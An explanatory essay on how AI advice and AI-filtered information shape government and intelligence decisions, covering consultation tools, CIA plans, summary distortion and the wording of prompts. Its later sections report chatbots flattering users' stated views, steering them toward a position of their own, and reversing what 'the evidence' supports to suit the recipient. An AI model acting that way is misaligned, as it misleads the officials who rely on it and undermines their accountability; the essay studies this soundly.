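# How AI Advice and AI-Filtered Information Could Change Democratic Decisions

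## How elected governments reach decisions, and where AI enters

Elected governments reach most of their decisions in stages, and the person who finally chooses does little of the earlier work. Officials collect information, weigh it and write up a few options. A decision-maker (the minister, president, legislator or commander with formal authority to choose) then picks one and defends it to parliament and to voters. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) at several of these stages. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write an answer to whatever text they receive; a chatbot is a language model that people use in conversation. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write that AI "increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies, and electoral systems", and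 think it too simple to ask whether this is good or bad for democracy. Much depends on which part of the work the AI does and who can check it.

### Six steps to a flood budget

Suppose a minister has £600 million to spend on flood defences next year. The minister and the sum are invented, but some details come from a similar decision in 2025, when Defra, the British environment ministry, rewrote the rules for allocating flood funding.

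Officials start by gathering information, such as river levels, engineers' inspection reports and letters from towns that flooded last winter. They used to read all of it themselves. Defra read and analysed each of the 380 responses to its consultation individually, including 25 from a single organised campaign, according to its *Summary of responses* (2025). A language model can now do the first sorting. Consult, a tool built by the UK government, grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The old way took months and cost about £100,000 per consultation, according to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*.

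The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, also compares Consult with two groups of human experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison gives Consult an advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The F1 score, which measures how far two sets of labels overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, which is still higher than the 0.74 the groups scored against each other, but by a smaller margin.

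In the next step, officials called analysts gather and weigh information for the decision-maker. They used to compare flood schemes with spreadsheets and a formula. A language model can now pull costs and risks out of hundreds of reports and propose a ranking. With either method, somebody has to decide what counts as a good scheme, and that choice matters a great deal to people at risk of flooding. In *A new approach to flood funding* (2025), the National Farmers' Union complained that the old British method favoured densely populated places and left farmers and rural communities at higher risk.

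Reading documents involves similar choices, which are easy to overlook. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents an experiment by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who analysed the same 63 United Nations documents in four ways, from close reading by five experts to a script that sent each document to a language model. The script produced 57 overlapping themes, which Turobov and Coyle reduced to nine using merging rules they wrote. They conclude that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". The experts also caught unstated assumptions that the models missed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the final themes would still depend on the merging rules.

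The third step is drafting the option set, the list of possible actions that goes before the decision-maker. Officials used to write it, usually after arguing among themselves. Now a model can produce a first draft from their notes. At its peak, 5,330 British officials used Redbox, a government tool that summarised long documents and drafted briefing notes. The government has since stopped developing it because technology companies now sell similar tools.

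The flood minister's draft might offer three options: new walls in two cities, repairs to old defences, or many small schemes in villages. It might leave out a fourth, which is to buy the houses on the most flood-prone stretch of coast and help the residents move. Unless the minister thinks to ask for that option, whoever prepared the draft has narrowed her choice before she makes it. Officials had this kind of influence long before computers. Political scientists call it agenda setting, the influence that a person or body gains by deciding which questions and options others consider.

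The minister then reads the papers, questions the people who wrote them, and chooses. She can now question a chatbot as well, as South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung has done with Google's Gemini.

A minister also has to explain her decisions in public. Officials and press officers used to write her speeches and her answers to parliamentary questions, and a language model can now draft both. Parliamentary answers are well suited to this. In October 2025 a member of parliament asked when Defra would announce the results of its flood consultation. The minister, Emma Hardy, replied that the new policy would "optimise funding between building new flood projects and maintaining existing defences", according to Parallel Parliament's *Flood Control* (2025). Another British tool, Parlex, analyses decades of parliamentary debates, according to London Daily. Officials could use it to guess who will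 object and why.

Last, parliament and the voters judge whether the minister spent the money well. They used to rely on committees, auditors, newspapers and their own experience of flooding. Now a voter can ask a chatbot. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, suggest that such conversations could lead people to the facts, but that the AI may sometimes do more than answer questions.

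### What a language model does

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

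Anything that shapes the answer must therefore do so through either the numbers inside the model that turn text into probabilities or the text the model receives.

During training, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal values to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer the developer wants. If the original text contained far more about concrete walls than about restoring wetlands, a question about flood protection with no further detail may well produce an answer about walls, even if nobody intended it.

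The text that a model receives combines the user's question with hidden instructions and retrieved documents, and the user may see only the question. A UK government guide describes the hidden instructions, or system prompt, as higher-level instructions that direct how a model responds to users or handles certain kinds of content. A department might use them to tell a model to keep every proposal within the current budget. The documents are added through a process the guide calls retrieval augmented generation. Software converts the passages in a document store into lists of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar content are close together, then adds the passages nearest to the question to the text. If the search misses an inspection report, the model can't use the report's contents unless it was trained on them.

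Finally, the user supplies the prompt, which consists of the question, instructions and context. Defra's *Prompting Guidance* advises staff to give the model enough context and detailed instructions to get a precise response. The question "Which towns need new walls?" leaves little room for an answer that proposes wetlands, while "How can we reduce flood damage?" leaves much more.

The minister controls very little of this. A company trained the model, a supplier or a technical team wrote the hidden instructions and chose the document store, and an official probably typed the question. She also cannot find out what produced an answer by asking the chatbot, because its explanation is more text from the same process. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from that source.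 Retrieval helps somewhat, since the model was at least given the passage. Bryson adds that anyone can open a source and see whether it supports the claim, whether a person or a chatbot cited it, though somebody needs the time to do so.

### Advice and automated decisions

In the flood example so far, the AI gives advice and a person with authority chooses. In an automated decision, the software itself grants or refuses something. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes both. Private insurers in the United States use algorithms to review, approve and deny health coverage, including for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a statute, and then ruled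 on the case himself.

The insurers' practice is much more alarming for the patient, but the patient knows about a refusal and can contest it. When an AI only gives advice, there may be nothing comparable to contest. Schneier and Sanders note that a judge may have no obligation to disclose that he consulted an AI.

Some uses of AI fall between advising and deciding. The FBI uses algorithms to assess the threat level and credibility of thousands of calls a day to its tip line. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, classes this as data analysis rather than automated execution. The algorithms formally make no decisions, but if agents only have time for the calls ranked highest, those ranked low get no follow-up. Similarly, if a flood ministry had software rank 900 grant applications and read only the top 100, the ranking would determine which applications were rejected unread.

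### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

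In the flood case the minister is the actor and parliament is one forum; courts, auditors and journalists can be others. She has to tell parliament what she did with the £600 million and why. Members can then question her about whether the information is adequate and her conduct legitimate, and may approve or condemn what she did. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaging television appearance. The forum that investigates does not have to impose them itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none are imposed, because without it the actor is only providing information.

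His definition excludes transparency and consultation, which governments like to count as accountability. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a ministry can publish every flood document it holds without any particular body examining them. Consultation doesn't qualify because it gathers views before a decision is made, while accountability involves examining the decision afterward. A ministry that used AI to hear from ten times as many residents might therefore become more responsive without becoming more accountable.

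In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), the head of Britain's civil service, recalls the Carltona principle, which dates from a 1943 court case. It holds that there is no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers. If a junior analyst ranks the flood schemes badly, the minister answers for it. Presumably she also answers for it when the analyst got the ranking from a language model. She still has a duty to explain the decision, but she may no longer be able to do so.

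### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about AI advice, as distinct from automated decisions, rests on four premises:

1. AI does more and more of the work that comes before a decision-maker's choice.
2. That work shapes the choice.
3. Decision-makers often cannot see the AI's influence, or cannot undo it.
4. Accountability assumes that they can.

If all four hold, decision-makers will become less able to give the account they owe. This could happen even when the AI advice is good. A minister could pick a better flood scheme than she would have found alone and still be unable to explain properly why she picked it.

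Software licences and surveys of who has tried a chatbot reveal little about whether AI is really doing more of the preparatory work. Better evidence would come from tracing particular briefings back to see which passages a model selected or wrote, and how much officials changed before decision-makers received them. If models mostly fixed grammar and booked meetings, the premise that AI is doing more of this work would be wrong. There is plenty of work to hand over. *AI and expertise*, Martin's article in the CIA's own journal, describes intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of "their senses and sense-making", and the agency has already produced a machine-written report. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicts that AI will work at the "subsurface" of a president's decisions, compiling and enhancing the available intelligence, though this forecast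 is weaker evidence than a count of actual use would be.

Testing whether preparatory work shapes choices requires an experiment. A decision that matches its briefing is weak evidence of influence, because good officials anticipate what their minister wants and draft accordingly. A researcher would have to give similar people the same underlying evidence, vary only the summary or the list of options, and see whether their choices change. If they don't, or if people's existing views matter far more, even widespread use of AI to draft briefings would have little political effect.

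The premise about seeing and undoing the influence involves two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. A minister may be unable to tell that a summary leans one way, yet correct for it once somebody warns her. Or she may notice in March that nobody considered moving the coastal residents, but be unable to fix the omission because the budget is due in April and no costings exist. Experiments would therefore have to test both whether readers can spot a slant and whether a warning, a second opinion or the original documents lead them back to the choices they would have made without it. If simple checks reliably did that, the premise would be much weaker. Turobov and Coyle built one such check into their own method by requiring a quotation from the document for every label the model assigns.

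The premise most open to challenge is that accountability requires ministers to know what influenced them, which is partly a question of principle. Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain and justify her conduct, but not to list everything that influenced her. Ministers have always depended on advisers whose omissions they could not see, the Carltona principle makes them answer anyway, and voters can remove a minister after a bad winter without knowing what was in her briefing papers. On this view AI is one more adviser. The reply is that a human adviser may remember why she left out the coastal option when a committee asks her, whereas a model asked the same question generates a new answer that may have nothing to do with how it drafted the list. Real inquiries could help decide between the two views. If parliaments, courts and auditors can reconstruct an AI-assisted decision from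 saved prompts, documents and drafts, and get reasons that survive questioning, then accountability doesn't depend on the minister knowing what influenced her, but it does if they get only an explanation that someone composed afterwards.

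## How AI selects and summarises what analysts see

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so they have a strong reason to hand some of the reading to machines. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, quote a director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the US government. He estimated that it would take eight million analysts to go through the next 20 years of imagery by hand.

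An analyst's work runs roughly in this order: collection, sorting, translation, summary, hypotheses, key judgements, review. An error at one stage becomes part of the material for the next. Only some of these errors leave a trace that a later reader could find.

### What the CIA has announced

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI "coworkers" would be part of every platform its analysts use within a couple of years. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said these would not do the analysts' thinking but would help to "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Key judgements are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and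 a busy decision-maker may read nothing else. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Politico (2026) described the 300 projects as ones the agency had tested, for purposes such as translation and processing large datasets. An agency can test a tool without ever giving it to analysts, so the figure is better evidence of the agency's ambition than of what its analysts use.

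Accounts of the AI-generated report differ on how far people were involved. Government Executive wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate it. Politico called it "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) ruled out any human involvement. An enthusiastic blog post on Legal Tech Monitor (2026), by someone who heard the speech, called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits spies. If that is right, the report may only have relayed what a source said, without assessing it. None of these accounts explains who chose the subject, who picked the material or whether anyone read the text before it went out, and people could have done all of this even if AI wrote every word.

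The NGA has a way to prevent this confusion. It labels each product that "no human hands" have touched, so that readers can see whether a machine interpreted the image or only handled the distribution. It was already circulating these products by June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, so the CIA's report was the CIA's first but not the first in American intelligence. In May 2026 a later NGA director promised a blueprint for an "AI first organization" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also wants to move quickly. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", he said, according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

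### Collection and sorting

Software has helped to sort satellite images for years. In a 2017 experiment that Blanchard and Taddeo describe, a model searched 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked 80 times faster. Analysts check the images such a model flags, so they can correct it when it mistakes a barn for a launcher, but nobody checks the images in which it misses a launcher.

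Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a foreign government will close its border next month. Ten thousand written reports come in, and 50 of them bear on the question. An AI filter passes her 500 reports and catches 90% of the relevant ones, so she sees 45 and misses five. Without the filter, if she had time for 500 reports and picked them at random, she could expect to find two or three of the 50.

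Suppose that five of the 50 reports contradict the rest and suggest that the closure is a bluff. If the filter drops those five, the analyst sees only the 45 reports that support the same conclusion, so she may well write that her sources agree and that she has high confidence.

If the filter lost five of the 50 reports at random, it would lose exactly the five dissenting ones about once in two million times, although it would lose at least one of them 42% of the time. But filters don't make mistakes at random. A filter trained on reports that earlier analysts found useful will give low scores to reports that look unfamiliar, perhaps because they come from a new source, use a minority language or repeat lorry drivers' gossip instead of ministry orders. Reports that contradict the prevailing view may well be unfamiliar in these ways. An agency therefore learns little about the danger from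 knowing only that its filter catches 90%, and also needs to know what the missing 10% have in common.

The analyst will notice the 455 useless reports that the filter let through and can complain about them. Somebody would have to search the other 9,500 to find the five useful reports the filter dropped. Reading 500 of those 9,500 at random would find at least one of the five only about 24% of the time, and the agency would have to read more than 1,200 for an even chance. It could do that for a few important questions, but hardly for all of them.

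### Translation and summary

Many of the reports will be in languages the analyst can't read, and a language model can translate them in bulk. She will notice if a sentence is garbled, but not if it reads fluently and "may close" has become "will close". A colleague who knows the language could catch the mistake if the agency kept the original and someone thinks to check it.

The language someone speaks can also affect how accurately a summary represents them. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise European Parliament debates and measured how accurately the summaries represented each speaker. The models represented people who spoke in languages other than English less accurately. They also systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate and represented left-of-centre parties more accurately than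 others. Instructing the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no difference. Having them summarise each speech separately and then combine the results reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but the differences by party and language remained. An analyst who pastes 45 reports into one prompt runs a similar risk that the summary will leave out those in the middle.

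AI summaries can also underrepresent unpopular views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and had several models summarise them. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority one. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research on scientific reviews in which models given conflicting evidence could drift toward "spurious consensus". Models may handle spies' reports differently from opinions and medical findings. Still, even if one or two of the dissenting border reports got past the filter, the summary could leave them out.

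The best figures on how summaries distort the information they keep come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. It looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping a number ("60% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Broad conclusions of these kinds appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

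DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models never exceeded 20%. A setting that makes a model's word choice as predictable as possible cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. For full articles, the models' odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times those of experts who had summarised the same articles for a medical digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

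These rates count some harmless changes. A summary that changes "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" may be as justified as the original, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claim was true. The tests also ended in March 2025, so the percentages describe models that most users have since replaced, although newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. For the border analyst, the dangerous change would be from "guards at one crossing received new orders" in a report to "border guards are receiving new orders" in the summary. She could at least catch this by comparing the two sentences.

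### Hypotheses

Next the analyst asks what could explain the material. The government may intend to close the border, it may be bluffing to win trade concessions, or a local commander may be acting on his own. A model can list explanations in seconds, and may include one she would have missed. She can test each against the evidence. But if the right explanation isn't on the list, she has to think of it herself, which is probably harder once she has seen a tidy list.

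Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that earlier technology gave analysts more data but left the reasoning to them, while generative AI takes part in the reasoning. She says it affects how analysts frame a problem and which answers they consider, long before they reach a conclusion, and can do so again each time they return to the problem. Pfaff therefore calls it "a co-author of analytic reasoning", and thinks analysts are moving from making sense of the evidence themselves to judging what the AI has made of it.

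She expects several harms to follow. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and AI may push them toward mainstream interpretations. Junior analysts may talk less with the mentors who teach them judgement. Analysts short of time may accept AI-written material uncritically.

Little of this is based on evidence from intelligence work. Pfaff reports no experiment, no data on mentoring and no count of assessments that changed because of AI. Her main support is distributed cognition, the theory that thinking takes place across people, tools and surroundings as well as inside individual heads. The theory makes co-authorship plausible, but it applies to maps and filing cabinets too, so it can't show that AI does something new. She also cites how a language model responds when asked whether it can reason, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence. The claim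 about mainstream interpretations has better support, because the studies of minority opinions and conflicting evidence are consistent with it.

Some evidence on overworked analysts comes from finance. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examined 46,853 cases of an American analyst reporting on a company, from before and after the data service FactSet added a generative AI tool in December 2023. After that, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources and came out sooner after companies announced their earnings, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model that used the same information did not get worse, so the information was probably fine and the analysts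 had too much of it to weigh. Xue and colleagues could see only who cited FactSet, not who used the AI tool. Their result also suggests a slightly different problem from Pfaff's, since an analyst can read everything critically and still run out of time.

The choice of model also matters. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis, first under neutral conditions and then under pressure toward a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions often shifted most under pressure. An agency that buys the model with the best accuracy score might therefore get one that readily finds support for whatever the agency's analysts already suspect. Later readers would see only a well-argued case, so someone would have to rerun the analysis with the pressure removed or reversed to discover the problem.

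### Key judgements

The evidence has already changed several times by the time the border analyst writes her key judgements. Suppose a guard who has been right twice and wrong once tells a trader that his unit may get new orders, and the trader tells a CIA officer. The officer writes that a guard expects new orders. The summary reads "guards expect orders to close the crossing", and the analyst writes in her key judgement that "the government will probably close the border". An aide then tells the president that the border is closing. Nobody has lied, and each version is a fairly reasonable shortening of the one before.

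In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw conclusions from a body of evidence and pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipients can no longer judge the evidence themselves, so they must decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon saw that this gives influence to whoever draws the conclusions, often someone quite junior who works close to where the information comes in. No large organisation can do without uncertainty absorption, because its leaders cannot read every report.

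Language models can read and summarise much of the material before any person has read the originals. An analyst who wrote her own summary knew roughly what she had left out, and a sceptical colleague could ask her about it. If she starts from an AI summary, she depends on it nearly as much as the president depends on her.

Words such as "probably" should preserve some doubt, but they are unreliable when a model chooses them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' expressions of doubt did not reliably match their internal confidence, meaning how strongly their calculations favoured the answer. Human analysts also misjudge probabilities, but a reviewer can at least ask them why they chose a word.

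Practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence service complain in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* that rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources "do not travel with the document". They blame these omissions on a shortage of labour. AI could record every source's reliability and the weight an analyst gave it, so that readers could inspect the basis for a conclusion. This would be an improvement on a two-page brief, though the practitioners admit that they have yet to prove it over a long track record. Because a model cannot reliably explain its own reasoning, they want the system to capture the judgements of human analysts. But even a perfect record of the analyst's reasoning would begin with the 45 reports she received, so the system would also have to record what the filter rejected.

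### Review

A reviewer can check any sentence in the draft against the report it came from. This catches invented facts, overgeneralisations and some mistranslations, but not omissions, because they leave no sentence to check. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) write in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of patients' medical records.

Researchers are trying to automate the detection of what AI summaries leave out. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It learned which sentences doctors tend to include, and it flags any that are missing from an AI summary, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. An intelligence agency could train a similar detector on its old assessments, but it would look for what past analysts considered important and would presumably miss anything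 they overlooked.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a method for detecting whether a summary omits a given fact. The method changes that fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall noticeably if the summary includes the fact and hardly move if it doesn't. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, each pair with one complete version and one that lacked a particular fact. Given one summary of each kind, the method ranked the incomplete one as more suspect 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best rival method they tested. But the method's score also reacts to harmless changes of wording, and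 correcting for this lowered the success rate to between 59% and 62%. A person also has to specify which fact to look for, and a reviewer who knows that would have little need for the software.

Human analysts need review as well, because they can have an incomplete view of the evidence even when no AI has filtered it. In 2025 the CIA declassified its review of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. It found that the analysts had a compressed timetable and uneven access to restricted information, and that agency heads were too involved. The CIA also objected to the inclusion of a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of uncorroborated claims about Donald Trump and Russia. The review did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

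On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 more CIA products from the past decade or so, on the grounds that they fell short of professional standards and were not independent of politics. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence agencies, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports, and an internal review under Ellis reached the same conclusion. The agency released redacted versions of three, which covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020) and women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021). Each appeared under a different president (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*).

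Others dispute that judgement. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, points out that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing intelligence on the 2016 election. He defends the extremism report, which concentrated on supporters of groups such as National Action and the Nordic Resistance Movement, both named in the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy. The report also described a type of female propagandist, and an American court later sentenced a prominent example to 30 years in prison. Former officials who read the three reports found no sign of bias or poor work, and thought the reports reflected the priorities of past administrations. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

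Nineteen products out of hundreds is a poor measure of how often human analysts get things wrong, because it counts only what a politically appointed board objected to and leaves out any error the board did not notice or did not mind. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports* cites an unnamed senior CIA official who complained that some sources were biased, but also that the subjects were inappropriate for the agency. Evidence that the extremism report was accurate cannot settle whether the CIA should have written it. The border analyst's filter depends on a similar choice about what matters.

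Seven weeks after the retractions, Ellis announced the AI coworkers that will compare drafts with the agency's standards. Politico noted that he did not directly address the argument about bias. If the CIA builds its current leaders' views on suitable subjects and acceptable sources into that software, analysts will face objections based on those views while they are still drafting, before there is a finished report that someone could defend, as Stabile could with the 2021 report.

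## How the wording of a question changes the advice leaders get

A leader who puts a question directly to a chatbot bypasses the analysts and their reviewers. South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung did this publicly in October 2026. On 20 October, Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a cabinet meeting that Lee chaired. The opposition objected to his attendance. Heads of investigative bodies had usually stayed away to protect their independence, since they may have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini supporting his position, under the heading "I asked Gemini" (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

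According to the news site NewsTomato (2026), the legal provisions listed in Lee's post included an article of the constitution that places executive power in a government headed by the president, and articles of the Government Organization Act on his supervision of agencies and on who may sit in on cabinet meetings. Kim Min-ji (2026) of the news site iNews24 reported that Gemini's answer also called the objections "unconstitutional obstinacy" and "sophistry".

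Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer had described regular attendance as inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, who received a similar warning, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked instead about the corruption trials suspended when Lee took office, and announced that Gemini's answer was that they should "of course" resume.

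Lee's office replied that he "only checked facts on laws with the AI" and had not asked it how to govern. Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were ignoring basic facts. This defence covers only part of what he posted. Whether the law puts the agencies under the president is close to a question of fact, which anyone can check by reading the articles. But a law that allows the chiefs to attend doesn't make their attendance wise or objecting to it unconstitutional. Kim Jae-won had asked about public confidence, so his answer and the legal part of Lee's could both be right. Lee seems to have seen that the worry was not purely legal, because he also promised not to direct particular investigations.

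He did publish the answer, which let his critics argue with it. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do", but when they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, points out that these remarks don't reveal whether Trump consults chatbots on policy at all. If he does, nobody outside his circle can ask the same question and see how a chatbot answers it.

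### Three reasons for different answers

Because a model's word choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. Suppose 70% of Gemini's answers to a particular neutral question would approve of the chiefs' attendance and the rest would disapprove. Two politicians who each asked it once would get opposite answers 42% of the time. A politician who wanted disapproval could ask the same neutral question five times, have an 83% chance of getting at least one disapproving answer, and post only that answer.

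Before comparing two prompts, a researcher has to measure random variation by sending the same prompt perhaps 100 times, each in a new conversation, and counting how often each answer appears. Otherwise, any difference between the two prompts' answers might be due to chance.

The second cause is the framing of the question and the context that comes with it. "Does the law allow the chiefs to attend?" and "Could their attendance damage trust in investigations?" are different questions, and a good lawyer would also answer them differently. Framing is a more serious problem when two prompts ask for the same thing but get different answers, for example because one says "attend" and the other says "report to the president at". A researcher can test for this by changing one phrase, keeping the facts and the request fixed, and running each version many times. If the answers differ more between versions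 than between runs of the same version, the phrase affected the answers.

Sycophancy, the third cause, is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views it attributes to the user. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a study of five chatbots whose answers moved toward whatever view the user expressed, even when the substance of the question stayed the same. According to that study, this is partly a result of training, because people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. A researcher can test for sycophancy by keeping the question the same and adding only a sentence that gives the user's opinion, such as "I think the chiefs should attend" or "I think they should stay away". A third version with no opinion provides a baseline.

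The version with no opinion matters because a model can also lean one way regardless of what the user thinks. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from steering, in which a model moves users toward a position of its own. Suppose Gemini recommends attendance whoever asks. Its answer would look like flattery when given to Lee, and the same answer would look like independence when given to Kim Jae-won.

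We can't separate these causes using the Korean politicians' posts. The politicians asked different questions and had obvious political reasons to publish only the answers that helped them, and we can learn little from a few published answers about how often each would come up. Na may be right that Lee's question was biased, but the answer she received is weak evidence for it.

### Changing the recipient and the source

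AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, ran more controlled tests that varied the context given in a prompt. Guidance for officials often recommends adding such context, for example which minister a briefing is for. Oliver Marsh and Michele Loi report the results in AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

In one test, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing of the German parliament's digital affairs committee asked the chatbot to answer two emails and to judge in each reply whether the evidence better supported strong AI regulation or the case against it. The first email came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the second from the office of Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, of the centre-right CDU. Both offices asked what the evidence "most strongly supports" and said they wanted to acknowledge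 uncertainties. The chatbot wrote in its reply to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and in its reply to Merz's office that it favoured caution. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

The emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and worried about market concentration, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about the cost of compliance. The subject lines also differed, and the prompt told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which a human speechwriter might also take as a request for arguments supporting the recipient's position. The test therefore shows that a chatbot can reverse what it says about "the evidence" to suit the recipient, but not whether the name, the party, the stated opinion or the instruction to be helpful caused the reversal. A good next step would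 be to swap the two names and leave the rest of each email unchanged. Each politician's office would normally see only its own reply, so it would miss the contradiction that an analyst comparing the two would notice.

In the other test, the chatbot rated the strength of an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The explanation for the lower score was that such a group was unlikely to hold this view. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent of nuclear power.

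AlgorithmWatch stresses that these tests were small and can't show how often such reversals happen. Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular presumption.

For the source tests in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) ran 26 evaluations with two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each of which rated an argument several times as its supposed source changed. In eight evaluations, the ratings stayed the same. In one run, the rating of a case for loosening Germany's limit on borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a German politician known for fiscal conservatism, who would not be expected to make that case. The models usually gave these ratings one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings may also have affected later ones.

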